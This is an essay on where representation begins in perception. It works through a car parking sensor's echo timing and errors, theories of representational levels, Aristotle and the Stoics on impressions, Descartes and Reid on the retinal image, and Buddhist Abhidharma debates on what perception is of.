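# Sensor readings, perceptual content and where representation begins in machine perception

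## The steps from a sensor to a represented world

Machine perception is the use of sensors and computation to inform a machine about its surroundings. A camera turns light into pixel values, a microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and software uses these signals to work out, for example, the position of a pedestrian or the words in a sentence. Animals do something comparable with their eyes and ears. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers say that both machines and animals *represent* parts of the world, meaning that some state inside them stands for, or is about, something usually outside them.

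A thing can be affected by the world without representing it. Mud keeps the print of a foot but does not perceive the foot. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of tree rings. An onlooker can count the rings to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them. Rings and footprints are causal traces, effects from which somebody could infer a cause. The states of a camera chip or a retina are also effects of the world, and many further states lie between them and what the machine or animal finally does. It is difficult to say which of these states represent something and which are only traces.

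### A parking sensor

A car's parking sensor is simple enough to follow from end to end. *Ultrasonic Sensing Basics*, a technical note by Toa and Whitehead from the chip maker Texas Instruments, describes the usual design. The sensor is a piezoelectric transducer, which converts voltage into vibration and back, so it serves as both loudspeaker and microphone. It emits a short burst of sound above 20 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Some of the sound bounces off a wall behind the car and returns to the sensor.

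The wall is the *distal object*, the thing out in the world. The echo that reaches the bumper is the *proximal stimulus*, the energy that arrives at the sensor. The echo shakes the transducer, which produces a small oscillating voltage. Circuits amplify and digitise the voltage, filter out frequencies outside the burst's range, and smooth what remains into a single hump that rises and falls with the loudness of the echo. When the hump crosses a preset threshold, the unit records the time since it sent the burst. The voltage and the recorded time are both *sensor readings*, because the sensor produces them when the world acts on it, but from here on "the reading" means the time.

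Suppose it is 11.7 milliseconds. Sound travels at 343 metres a second in dry air at 20 °C, and the burst has gone out and come back, so the distance is

d = v × t / 2 = 343 × 0.0117 / 2 ≈ 2.0 metres.

The unit stores this figure, a later internal state, and compares it with a warning distance. The resulting behaviour is a series of beeps and, if the driver responds, braking.

### Content, vehicle and error

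A state's *content* is what it represents as being so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. Most philosophers of perception now use the word in something like the newspaper sense, and many of them define the content of an experience as the condition under which the experience would be accurate. The entry is about conscious experience, but the definition can also be applied to machines. If the figure in the parking unit has a content, it is that an obstacle stands 2.0 metres behind the bumper, and the figure is accurate when one does.

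The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that has the content, in this case a pattern of charge in a memory chip. The distance of two metres is part of the content, not a property of the charge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) find researchers confusing vehicle and content in work on neural networks, where "feature" sometimes means a component inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

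In colder air, the same echo time corresponds to a shorter distance. The speed of sound in air is roughly 331 metres a second plus 0.6 for every degree Celsius, which gives 325 at minus 10. At that temperature, an echo time of 11.7 milliseconds comes from a wall 1.9 metres away, but a unit that still multiplies by 343 calculates 2.0 metres. The timer has worked perfectly and the reading is the same as before, but the content is false, and overestimating the distance makes a collision more likely. This is *misrepresentation*, in which a state has a content that the world does not match on that occasion.

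To account for temperature, Texas Instruments (2020) recommends adding a temperature sensor and correcting the speed of sound before converting time to distance. With that correction, the same 11.7-millisecond reading gives a distance of 1.9 metres. The content therefore depends on what the rest of the system does with the reading, as well as on the reading itself.

A second sort of error can occur even when it isn't cold. Honda's *Parking Sensor System*, a page for owners, warns of false detections close to other vehicles that have sonar sensors, and Volvo Cars' *Park Assist limitations* also lists horns, wet tyres on asphalt and pneumatic brakes as causes. If a pulse from a neighbouring car arrives 11.7 milliseconds after the burst, with nothing behind the bumper, everything in the unit from the reading onwards is the same as in the ordinary case.

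| | Wall, air at 20 °C | Wall, air at −10 °C | Pulse from another car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal object | wall at 2.0 m | wall at 1.9 m | no obstacle |
| Proximal stimulus | echo of the burst | echo of the burst | another sensor's pulse |
| Sensor reading | 11.7 ms | 11.7 ms | 11.7 ms |
| Content of the computed figure | obstacle at 2.0 m | obstacle at 2.0 m | obstacle at 2.0 m |
| Accurate? | yes | no, about 10 cm too far | no |

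The reading misleads, but that doesn't make it wrong, since a thing can mislead without being the sort of thing that is accurate or inaccurate. In the encyclopedia's example, a car in a driveway may lead you to think that your neighbour is at home, but the car itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate. A reading of 11.7 milliseconds could be false as a measurement of delay if the clock ran slow, but only because designers gave the timer the function of measuring delay.

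### Two questions about the chain

Is the reading itself ever what a system perceives? And which state after the reading is the first to represent anything?

A sensor reading can be an object of detection when some other state has the task of tracking it, but ordinary parking requires no such state. An old tradition treats the reading, or something like it, as what is detected. Sense-datum theorists hold that when a white wall looks red, the perceiver is immediately aware of a private red item, a sense-datum, and perceives the wall only indirectly, through it. On the corresponding view of the car, the unit detects echo times and infers walls. The unit does calculate distance from echo time, but it does not follow that it detects the echo time. An engineer with an oscilloscope can perceive the transducer's voltage, but then the voltage is a distal object for her, and the proximal stimulus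 is the stimulation of her own eyes. Something similar can happen inside the car, where a further measurement can be about the state of the sensor. One chip that Toa and Whitehead describe also runs diagnostics on its transducer, checking its frequency, its driving voltage and how long it rings after a burst.

It is harder to say where representation starts. Some philosophers place it well after sensing. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid treated the sensory part of experience as raw feeling that represents nothing, and held that only the accompanying judgement can be accurate or inaccurate. Charles Travis holds that experience just presents our surroundings to us. For example, when you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, error becomes possible only when you take them to be having an affair. If we apply either view to the car, nothing in it would be true or false until a later stage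 interpreted the echo as an obstacle.

Tracing the causes of a sensor reading does not settle what it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) restates an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor: the path from a dog to the brain state it produces includes many points, such as the reflected light and the image on the retina, and causation does not pick out one of them as what the brain state is about. The figure in the parking unit is likewise caused by the wall, the returning sound and the voltage. If we say that it represents only the sound, a pulse arriving 11.7 milliseconds after the burst, then it is correct even in freezing air or when the pulse came from another car, and we can no longer cite an error in the figure to explain why the car hit the wall. According to Martínez, it is widely agreed that a theory of representation should allow states to have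 distal contents and to misrepresent. Most current theories try to meet both constraints by appealing to a state's function, which is what the state is supposed to do.

### Four aspects and three levels

Much of the disagreement about which states represent comes from people using "represent" to mean different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these uses by four aspects of an internal state.

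A state *carries information* about a condition when it depends statistically on that condition, so that learning the state changes the probability of the condition. The information is *useful* when it bears on the system's goals. For example, an ultrasonic echo carries information about how hard a surface is, which vacuum robots use to tell floor types apart but a car avoiding collisions can ignore. Information is in a *usable format* when the parts downstream could extract it. The standard example is the retina, whose output contains enough information to identify the object in view, but only after much further processing. Finally, a state is *actually used* when it causally affects what happens next.

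The review builds three levels from these aspects, each a way of working with the concept. At **Level 1**, every state that carries information is a representation. The raw voltage of the parking sensor qualifies, and so does a person's heart rate, which represents excitement. Machine learning researchers commonly use the term this way, calling any activity in a network's hidden layers a representation of the input, which lets them study which encodings work best without arguing about definitions. But Level 1 can't account for error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anybody's, so by this standard nothing in her has gone wrong. The same is true of the parking unit in January. Its echo times vary with distance as strictly as they did in July,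 and the reading would have been longer if the wall had been farther away (counterfactual dependence). Level 1 also doesn't determine what a state is about, since a state usually correlates with many things at once, and it allows causes to represent their effects as readily as effects represent their causes.

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) offers a stricter measure that still uses only information. It measures representation as the information that internal states share with the environment given the states of the sensors, written I(E; M | S), where E is the environment, M the internal states and S the sensors. A distance computed from the present echo alone would score zero, because it adds no information to the reading. If a thin pole slips into what Volvo Cars calls the "signal shadow", where the sensors temporarily lose it, a unit that remembered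 earlier echoes, and so kept some trace of the pole, could score above zero. On this measure, representation begins after the sensor, when the system holds something about the world that its present input lacks, but the measure still does not supply a notion of error.

A state meets **Level 2** if it could contribute to success because its information is relevant to a goal, is in a format that something downstream could use, or both. Researchers usually test format with a linear decoder, which tries to recover a property as a weighted sum of the measured activity, as neural network probes often do. The parking sensor's raw waveform fails this test because no weighted sum of its samples gives the distance to the wall. The echo time passes because, at a given temperature, distance is the echo time multiplied by a constant, so by this test the reading already counts as a representation.

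Level 2 also allows for error. People see faces in electrical sockets, and Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a face-selective region of the brain responds to sockets just as it does to faces. At Level 1, the response correctly represents "face or socket". Once we assume that the task is to identify other people, the response to a socket becomes an error. Likewise, if a sensor's response represents "obstacle or neighbour's pulse" at Level 1, its response to a neighbour's pulse becomes a false alarm once we assume that the task is to detect obstacles. But the analyst chooses the task and the decoder, and a different choice gives a different answer about what the state represents. For example, an encrypted file represents its original text for whoever has the key. A state can also pass every test of usability even if nothing in the system uses it.

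At **Level 3** a state has to be used. The evidence comes from *intervention*, which means changing the state directly and observing what follows. Neuroscientists think a region of a monkey's visual cortex represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgements of direction. An engineer could test the car in the same way by overwriting the stored 2.0 with 0.3 and listening for a change in the beeps. If the beeps change, the car is using the number. A copy of the number in a log that no part of the car reads would fail the test, however accurate it was, like the tree rings.

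Errors at this level are states that have the effect appropriate to something absent, as when a robot hand closes on nothing. Baker and colleagues add misuse, where good information leads to the wrong action, and they classify the prism glasses case this way. This distinction separates the parking sensor's two failures fairly well. In freezing air, the echo time still carries information about the distance, but the conversion gets the distance wrong. With the stray pulse, the echo time carries no information about an obstacle, so a better conversion would not help.

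The use criterion has problems too. Causal roles are hard to isolate in a brain, and the criterion excludes states that matter only for later learning, such as a foreign phrase memorised by sound but not yet understood. The parking sensor shows another problem. Changing the raw voltage also changes the beeps, because every link in a causal chain affects the outcome. Baker and colleagues accept that a causal effect alone is not enough and that a researcher must show an effect of the kind the supposed content would predict, which brings back assumptions about what the system is for.

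Showing that a system represents something does not settle whether it feels anything. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) cite the patient TN, who avoided obstacles in a corridor despite blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex often report no visual experience. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes a dispute over whether blindsight is weak conscious vision, as some researchers suspect. However that dispute is resolved, Baker and colleagues hold that a theory of consciousness would need more than their three levels provide.

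Baker and colleagues give practical reasons for not treating only the highest level as real representation. A Level 2 study shows how a system could possibly do something, while a Level 3 study shows how it actually does it. Someone designing a network to be retrained for another task may need only a Level 2 study. The levels also don't simply add one condition after another. For example, a rat's brain activity can trace a route the rat has never taken. This activity may help the rat plan, and so counts at Level 2, even though it carries no information about the rat's present surroundings. A Level 3 study can establish that a system uses a state without settling the state's format or exact content.

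In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, the team asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Answers varied, but nobody claimed to publish at a higher level than the one at which they think. The most likely reason is that evidence of use is hard to obtain. This ranks the levels in a sense, though only by how hard it is to gather evidence for them.

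The choice of level still depends on the question, but some questions narrow it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes the possibility of misrepresentation to be characteristic of content, and says that misrepresentation explains why something goes wrong downstream, often in behaviour. Someone asking why the car backed into a wall in January wants that kind of explanation, which is not available at Level 1.

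## The seal in wax and the picture in the eye

Ancient philosophers often described perception as an object leaving its likeness in the perceiver, as a signet ring leaves its design in wax. But the mark in the wax is only a causal trace, so anyone who uses the comparison has to explain what a perceiver has that wax lacks. A related problem arose in the seventeenth century, when students of optics found that the eye contains something very like a picture of the scene in front of it and had to decide whether that picture is what we see.

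### Wax, plants and scented air

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, defines a sense as a power to receive the sensible forms of things without their matter (Book II, chapter 12). A form here is a quality such as a colour, a flavour or a temperature, and the matter is the stuff that has it. He compares this to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring without its gold or iron. In the same way, a colour acts on sight because of the sort of colour it is, whether it belongs to a rose or a cloak.

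The rest of the chapter is largely about things that the world affects but that don't perceive. Aristotle says plants have a modest kind of soul, the capacity to feed and grow, and he knows that their temperature can rise and fall. They still don't feel warmth, he explains, because they lack a "mean". An animal's organ of touch lies between hot and cold, so it can respond to departures in either direction, and its sensitivity consists in that balance. (Too strong a stimulus upsets the balance, he adds, as violent plucking puts a lyre out of tune.) Heat instead affects a plant by "form-and-matter together".

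Air is a harder case. Something smelly makes the air around it smelly, so the odour affects the air as well as the nose. Aristotle asks what smelling is besides being affected in this way. In J. A. Smith's translation he answers that smelling is "an observing of the result produced", which suggests that the nose first takes on the odour and something else then inspects it. In the Greek he writes only that to smell is to perceive, whereas the air becomes perceptible. This doesn't imply a separate inspector, but it hardly explains what perceiving is.

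The wax also receives a form without matter, yet it perceives nothing. So the phrase either means more than it seems to or gives only part of the definition of perception.

### What happens inside Aristotle's eye

Scholars have disagreed about this phrase for half a century. Victor Caston, in *The Spirit and the Letter*, traces the dispute to a 1974 footnote in which Richard Sorabji wrote that the sense organ literally takes on the quality of its object. Sorabji later described the process in more detail in *Intentionality and Physiological Processes*. In his account, when you look at a poppy, a small patch of the jelly inside your eye turns red in the matching shape, without any particles of the poppy entering the eye. Nobody has seen this happen, but the jelly lies deep inside the eye, and the Greeks had no instrument that would have shown them that it stays clear.

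His best evidence is Aristotle's remark that we don't notice things exactly as hot or cold as we are. Aristotle's explanation is that the organ has to start out unlike its object and become like it, and it can't acquire a temperature it already has. This works only if feeling heat involves heating up. If the organ received a coded signal, such as a vibration, or if "receiving the form" just meant becoming aware of it, nothing would stop us from feeling water at our own temperature.

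Myles Burnyeat denies that Aristotle had any such process in mind. *Sense Organs and the Activity of Sensation in Aristotle* (Magee, 2000) quotes Burnyeat's original claim that "no physiological change is needed" for the eye to become aware of its object. On this reading, to receive warmth without its matter is to notice the warmth without becoming warm. In *De Anima II 5*, Burnyeat (2002) finds support in an earlier chapter of the same work, where Aristotle distinguishes two sorts of alteration. In the ordinary sort, one quality drives out another, as when fire heats cold air. In the other, something exercises a capacity without losing anything, as when somebody begins to use knowledge they already have. Aristotle puts perceiving with the second sort. Burnyeat admits that he once went too far in denying that perceiving is an alteration in any sense, but he still holds that it involves no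 material process, only standing conditions such as a transparent eye. He doesn't recommend the theory, because it makes awareness a basic power of animal matter, which he thinks we can no longer believe.

Magee sides with neither of them. Against Burnyeat, he points to what Aristotle says about glare and noise. A loud sound leaves us briefly unable to hear, whereas thinking about something very intelligible doesn't make us worse at thinking about easier things. Aristotle infers from this contrast that the intellect has no bodily organ, and the inference fails unless sounds and colours act physically on the sense organs. Aristotle also holds that ordinary objects can dull us to fainter ones, so this physical action isn't confined to extreme cases. But Magee thinks a literally coloured eye would conflict with Aristotle's requirement that the eye be transparent, and he proposes that the organ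 undergoes a physical activity that doesn't replace one quality with another.

For Aristotle, the colour of a surface depends on its proportion of white to black. Caston suggests a different compromise, in which the organ could take on that proportion in some other pair of opposites without turning that colour. Perception would then depend on something closer to a code than a copy, but Sorabji's point about lukewarm things counts against this proposal.

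The case for some physical change in the organ seems strong to me, because both the dulling of the senses and the blind spot in touch are hard to explain without one. But that change doesn't by itself make the organ's new state the thing we perceive. In his 1974 article Sorabji supposed that we are aware of the coloration in our own eyes, but in the later essay he says that Aristotle normally has us receive forms in our sense organs without perceiving them there. He looks elsewhere for what an animal learns about the world by perceiving it. A dog on a trail perceives the scent as coming from a certain direction. A lion perceives that the ox is near, and a patch of colour in the jelly of its eye doesn't represent that nearness.

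A physical change doesn't explain why plants don't perceive, either, since a plant in the sun literally becomes hot. Sorabji's defenders can reply that the plant takes in warm matter, such as air, while a sense organ takes in none. Roreitner (2025), in *Reception of Forms without the Matter and Its Unmoved Causes*, objects that a plant warmed from inside by warm air has still received the form of heat, which Aristotle says plants can't do. Burnyeat's answer faces the same objection, because a plant that becomes hot has become like the hot thing in form, whatever else has happened to it.

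Roreitner's own solution depends on whose form it is. A warmed plant acquires heat as a quality of its own, while a perceiver receives the heat as still belonging to the thing outside. He reads the wax in the same way, since the letter carries the mark *of the owner's ring*, and with it the owner's authority, wherever it goes. He proposes a kind of counterbalancing as the mechanism. Heat pushes the organ away from its neutral state, the organ pushes back, and the push needed to stay neutral measures the heat. A pair of scales works on a similar principle, since the weights that level the beam show how heavy the parcel is. Roreitner argues that the soul need not already sense the heat to know how hard to push, because living bodies adjust themselves to their condition all the time without any cognition, as in nutrition.

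Plants are a problem for this reply because they feed too. If a plant also regulates itself, counterbalancing can't be the whole difference between a plant and a perceiver. Roreitner accepts this and locates the rest of the difference in the purpose of the process. Nutrition keeps the balance to preserve the body, while perception uses a similar balance to tell one thing from another. So on the reading that deals best with plants, perceiving differs from being affected in the function of the change.

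### A dent or an alteration

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, adopted the comparison with wax but disagreed about how literally to take it. Zeno defined an impression, *phantasia* in Greek, as an imprint on the soul. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus (c. 280—207 B.C.E.)*, he did not explain what he meant, and his successors disagreed. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote some four centuries later, reports that Cleanthes, Zeno's successor as head of the school, thought the imprint had hollows and ridges, like the mark of a ring. This made sense to the Stoics because they held that the soul is a body.

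Chrysippus, the next head, thought Cleanthes' view absurd. If you thought of a triangle and a square together, the same piece of soul would have to be triangular and square at once. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, gives the more general objection that several stamped marks can't occupy the same spot at the same time. Hankinson, in *Stoic Epistemology*, adds that a new seal pressed into the same wax ruins the old one, so on Cleanthes' view we could have no memory. We could have no skills either, since the Stoics defined a skill as a system of impressions exercised together.

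Chrysippus concluded that by "imprint" Zeno must have meant an alteration. Sextus reports his comparison to air, which takes many different blows and undergoes many alterations together when many people speak at once. A single microphone in that room would likewise carry several voices in one voltage. Hankinson calls "alteration" explanatorily unhelpful, which is fair, since the word doesn't specify which alterations are impressions. And Cleanthes might have answered that the soul has room for more than one dent, as a long strip of wax has room for many seals. Still, Chrysippus had noticed that an impression of a triangle need not be triangular, which the wax picture hides. In the terms of the previous section, the shape belongs to the content, and the vehicle can have some other form.

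The Stoics also wanted to know which impressions we can trust. They called a trustworthy one "cataleptic", from a verb meaning to grasp. Zeno began with three conditions and added a fourth under pressure:

1. It comes from an existing object.
2. It agrees with that object.
3. The object has stamped it on the soul, in detail, with its own peculiar features.
4. It is of a kind that could not have come from something that does not exist.

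The condition on origin is causal. The condition on stamping is mostly causal too, since it specifies how the object must produce the impression, but it also requires detail. Agreement is a matter of accuracy, and an impression could meet that condition by luck. The last condition concerns what else could have produced an impression like this one, a question that comes up again in modern causal theories of perception.

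The Stoics' own examples show why they needed both causation and agreement. A madman may have an impression that comes from nothing. Orestes, in Euripides' play, has one that comes from his sister Electra but presents her as a Fury hunting him down. A mark in wax can be blurred, or forged to fool a reader, but the mark itself can't be false in the way Orestes' impression is. Once the Stoics allowed for Orestes, they were using "impression" for something that can be wrong, so the seal was no longer a good model of it.

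Arcesilaus, the sceptical head of Plato's old school, forced the fourth condition on Zeno. He argued that if a true impression and a false one could be exactly alike, having the true one wouldn't put you in a position to know. Zeno agreed, and ruled such pairs out by definition. Arcesilaus then argued that every true impression could have a false double. The Stoics replied that a person with a trustworthy impression picks out real differences with a craftsman's skill, since such impressions have a distinctive mark, as horned snakes do among snakes. Hankinson thinks the sceptic has a good dilemma. If we can find the mark by inspecting the impression, why should it guarantee where the impression came from? And if the mark is a fact about where the impression came from, how do we recognise it? This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but not for a theory of representation, because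 a false double still represents something.

The Epicureans and the Stoics gave different accounts of what an impression is of and where error enters. The Epicureans held that objects shed thin films of atoms which strike the eye. Sorabji explains that they could therefore call every perceptual appearance true, because each is true of the film that arrives. On their account, a square tower looks round from far away because its film is round by the time it reaches the eye, and the mistake lies in the opinion that the tower is round. This is like saying that a parking sensor's reading is correct about the sound it received, even when the sound came from another car. It makes the senses infallible only about the films. The Stoics thought error could come earlier, since an impression can already disagree with its object before the mind gives or withholds its assent. They also thought that an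 impression gives access to its object. Hankinson quotes an ancient report that it "reveals both itself and what produced it".

### The upside-down picture

In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler published an account of the eye as an optical instrument. Light from each point of a scene spreads across the whole front of the eye, and the cornea and lens bend it so that it meets again at one point on the retina, the sensitive layer at the back. Rays from the top of a tree cross rays from the bottom on the way in, so the treetop lands low on the retina and the trunk lands high. Left and right change places too. In his *Optics* of 1637, René Descartes described how to see this image. The observer takes the eye of an ox or a newly dead person, cuts away the coats at the back, covers the gap with thin paper or eggshell, and fits the eye into a hole in the shutter of a dark room. A small, upside-down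 picture of the street appears on the covering.

Kepler worried that the picture on the retina is upside down. Medieval writers on optics had traced the rays so that they did not cross inside the eye, partly because they wanted an upright image. But an inverted picture is a problem only if we assume that the picture is what we see. In that case, we ought to see everything upside down, unless something further in turns the picture over.

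"Upside down" describes how the picture is placed in relation to the scene, and only someone who sees both can compare them. Descartes's experimenter in the dark room can do that, though the ox never could. An animal needs a reliable relation between places on its retina and directions in the world, so that light falling low on the retina leads it to look or reach up. Similarly, a camera's lens throws an inverted image onto the chip, and the manufacturer only has to make the bottom row of the chip supply the top row of the photograph.

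Experimental evidence suggests that an upright retinal image is no help. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his retinal images the right way up. The world looked upside down to him, and he reached in the wrong direction. Over eight days he learned to move about with few mistakes, though psychologists have disagreed about whether things ever came to look upright to him. His early errors resemble those of the person in prism glasses in the previous section. The lenses had changed how positions on his retina corresponded to directions of reach, and he needed practice to reach accurately again.

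### Descartes's engravings and Reid's distinction

In the *Optics*, Descartes argues against the theory that objects send small images of themselves into the brain for the soul to look at. He thought its supporters had noticed that a picture can make us think of what it depicts, and had concluded that the brain must work with pictures too. He replies that words make us think of things they look nothing like. An engraving shows forests, towns and even storms with a little ink on flat paper, and often does better by not resembling its subject, since the rules of perspective require a circle to be drawn as an oval. And a blind man can tell trees, stones and water apart with a stick, although the stick transmits only movement.

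So the motions in the brain need not resemble the objects that cause them, and the question, according to Descartes, is how they enable the soul to perceive all the different qualities of those objects. He therefore disagrees with any theory, such as those of some Buddhist philosophers, that says a perception must resemble an object to be a perception of it. He treats the inverted image in the eye similarly, comparing it to a blind man holding two crossed sticks. The man feels the object on his right with his left hand and the one on his left with his right hand, but he isn't confused about where they are.

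The argument shows that representation doesn't require resemblance, but it shows much less about what representation does require. To explain why a given motion makes us see red and not green, Descartes can say only that nature has ordained it, which is an appeal to God's design of human beings. The same question is easier to answer for the parking unit. The charge in its memory doesn't resemble a wall, but we can explain why it stands for a distance by pointing to the unit's designers and to the comparison the unit makes next.

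He also found it hard to give up the idea of a picture. He thought that the retinal image continued into the brain and reached a small gland at its centre, and in the *Treatise on Man* he describes the soul as directly considering the figures traced there. Yet in the *Optics* he warns against supposing that we have more eyes inside the brain to look at the picture. The two passages can be reconciled, if at all, by saying that the figures on the gland act on the soul without the soul seeing them.

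Thomas Reid makes this separation explicit in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). When we see a tree, light from it makes an *impression* on the eye, a physical change that continues through the nerve to the brain without our being aware of it. Then comes a *sensation*, a feeling in the mind that resembles nothing in the tree. Then comes *perception*, which for Reid consists of a conception of the tree and an immediate conviction that it is there. Nature joins these stages, he says, and we don't know how. To show how sensation differs from perception, he compares "I feel a pain" with "I see a tree". The sentences have the same grammar, but the tree is distinct from our seeing it, while the pain is nothing more than the feeling.

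On this scheme the retinal picture belongs entirely to the impression. People can see all their lives without learning that they have retinas, so the picture can be a means of seeing without being something we see. Reid therefore rejected the usual explanation of upright vision, which he found in Kepler and Descartes. On that account, we feel a ray strike low on the retina and judge that it came from above, because rays cross in the eye. Reid objected that seeing a tree upright isn't a conclusion from premises, and that most people have never heard of the premises.

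Reid replaced it with a law that we see each point of an object along a straight line running from its image on the retina out through the centre of the eye. Anyone can test this law with a card and a pin. If you prick a small hole in the card, hold it a few centimetres from one eye against a bright sky, and raise the head of the pin between the card and the eye, the pin appears to come down from above. The law predicts this because the pin is too close to form an image and instead casts an upright shadow on the retina. The law only describes what happens, as Reid would have accepted, but it describes a use of retinal position that doesn't require anyone to look at the retina.

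Reid's account of perception is more doubtful. If perceiving includes believing, appearances should change when beliefs do. Sorabji cites Aristotle's counterexample that the sun looks about a foot across even to people who are convinced it is enormous. Since the appearance is wrong while the belief is right, the appearance must have its own content. The Stoic account seems better to me on this point, because it allows an impression to present things as being a certain way before anyone assents to it.

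### The viewer inside the head

Descartes's remark about extra eyes contains an argument that philosophers now use against any theory of inner pictures. The objection is that such a theory explains seeing by appealing to more seeing. If seeing a tree means having a picture of it inside you that an inner viewer sees, then that viewer must have a second picture that another viewer sees, and so on without end. A defender can stop the regress by saying that the inner viewer sees its picture directly, but if direct seeing is possible, we could have said from the start that the person sees the tree directly.

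The argument shows that a picture in the head can't explain sight by having a spectator, but its users sometimes suppose it proves more. It doesn't refute sense-datum theorists, who avoid the regress by making awareness of the inner item direct, though they leave awareness unexplained. It also doesn't show that there are no pictures in the head. There is one on each retina, and the first visual area of the cortex keeps much of the retina's layout, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the scene.

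The series can also end if the inner parts are less capable than the whole. Daniel Dennett has defended this reply. He argues that a theory may divide a perceiver into inner agents as long as each knows less than the one it helps to explain, until the last of them do work that a simple machine could do. The parking unit reaches that point quickly. The part that compares the stored distance with the warning distance is built so that one voltage switches another, and it doesn't see the number or anything else. An inner state can therefore guide a system's behavior without the system, or anything in it, looking at that state.

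Descartes himself described a case that needs no spectator. Replying to a critic of his *Meditations*, he said that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eyes can set off motions in the sheep's nerves and brain that make it run, without help from a mind. He did not regard this as perception in the full sense. But the motions in the sheep's brain do some of what we want from a representation, because they produce behaviour that is appropriate when a wolf is near.

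Being used can't just mean having effects, or the plants would qualify, since warmth inside a plant speeds its growth. The sheep's flight passes the stricter test that Baker and colleagues set, because running away is what a representation of a wolf should cause. If the light came from a grey dog, we could say that the sheep had mistaken the dog for a wolf. I am less sure than Aristotle was that every plant fails the test. A fruit tree that blossoms in a warm February and loses its blossom to frost in March has done what would have been right in spring.

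## The eye and the double moon in Buddhist philosophy

Buddhist philosophers in India held that a person contains no lasting self, so they had to explain perception without an inner viewer. They began from a formula in the Buddha's discourses, which states that visual consciousness arises in dependence on the eye and visible forms. The formula has counterparts for the other senses and for thought. Cox (1988), in *On the Possibility of a Nonexistent Object of Consciousness*, explains that the schools of northern India took both the organ and the object to be necessary for perception.

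The formula gives the two causes equal status, but when you look at a blue pot, you see the pot and not your eye. The parking sensor raises the same problem, since the transducer and the wall both help produce the number in the unit's memory, but the number is about the wall. Buddhists argued over this difference for centuries, among themselves and with their rivals. One short treatise from the debate concludes that nothing outside the mind is an object of perception.

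### Basis and object-support

A perception's *basis* (āśraya in Sanskrit) is the organ it depends on, and its *object-support* (ālambana) is what it is a perception of. Vasubandhu, who lived in the fourth or fifth century, discusses both in his *Treasury of Abhidharma*. Abhidharma is the systematic analysis of experience into brief elementary events. He also distinguishes the object-support from the object-field (viṣaya). Lin (2009) reports the definitions in *Object of Cognition in Dignāga's Ālambanaparīkṣāvṛtti*: the object-field is what a sense acts on, and the object-support is what the mind grasps.

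An opponent in the *Treasury* asks why only the eye counts as the basis of consciousness, when consciousness depends on both the eye and the object seen, such as a pot. Vasubandhu answers that changes in the organ alter consciousness in a way that changes in the object don't. His commentator Yaśomitra gives examples of the organ's effect: ointment soothes the eye and dust hurts it, old people see dimly, vultures see sharply, and everything looks yellow to someone with jaundice.

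That sounds false, because replacing the blue pot with a red one certainly alters what you see. Vasubandhu is more plausible if he means that the organ affects *how* we see whatever we look at, as a scratch on a lens marks every photograph, while the object affects *what* we see on one occasion. Even so, the jaundiced eye spoils the neat division, since it changes the colour that things appear to have. A perception varies with its organ and with its object, so variation can't by itself tell us which of the two the perception is of. (David Lewis's modern theory of seeing also relies on a form of dependence.)

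### Whether the eye sees

The Sarvāstivādins, whose name means roughly "those who hold that everything exists", past and future things included, held that the eye grasps the visible thing and consciousness is aware of it. The eye needs the support of consciousness to do this, but it is still the eye that does the grasping. According to Cox, consciousness registers the object only in a general way, as something visible, and other mental factors that accompany it pick out whether the thing is pleasant or unpleasant, male or female. The sense organ, its object and consciousness all exist in the same moment.

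Followers of a teacher called Dharmatrāta replied that visual consciousness does the seeing. One objection from the Sarvāstivādins was that if consciousness saw, we ought to see through walls, because a wall can't stop something immaterial. Dharmatrāta's followers answered that consciousness of a thing behind a wall never arises. They added that we do see things through glass, crystal and water, which are material too, so a physical barrier doesn't always prevent sight.

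Vasubandhu then reports a third view, which he attributes to the Sautrāntikas, a group that gave the Buddha's discourses more authority than the later treatises. They compare the debate to chewing on empty space. Visual consciousness arises in dependence on the eye and visible forms, and they hold that nothing in this process sees or is seen, because there are only causes and results. We may still say in ordinary conversation that the eye sees, as long as we don't take the phrase too seriously. Kritzer (2003), in *Sautrāntika in the Abhidharmakośabhāṣya*, finds the same position in the *Yogācārabhūmi*, a large Buddhist compendium, which supports it on the grounds that everything arises from many causes, nothing lasts longer than a moment, and there are no real actions.

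Saṅghabhadra, a Sarvāstivādin critic of Vasubandhu, identified this as the view of the Dārṣṭāntikas, who were either the forerunners of the Sautrāntikas or the same people under another name. Kritzer notes that the earlier Dārṣṭāntikas had instead attributed seeing to a combination of consciousness and its accompanying mental factors, which includes neither the eye nor the object.

The Sautrāntika reply is a good answer to the view that some link in the causal chain must do the seeing. It means we don't need to decide whether the transducer, the timer or the comparator in a parking unit detects the wall. But the reply makes the original problem harder. If there are only causes and results, and the eye and the pot are both causes, it is unclear why the result should be a perception of the pot rather than of the eye.

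### Taking on the object's aspect

In the ninth chapter of the *Treasury*, Vasubandhu asks what consciousness does when it "is aware" of something, and answers that it does nothing. We say that an effect conforms to its cause, although it performs no act of conforming and only comes into existence resembling the cause, as a seedling resembles its parent plant. Similarly, a perception is aware of a thing because it comes into existence with the thing's *aspect* (ākāra). The eye also helps to produce the perception, but Vasubandhu says we call it awareness of the object and not of the eye because the perception doesn't have the eye's aspect.

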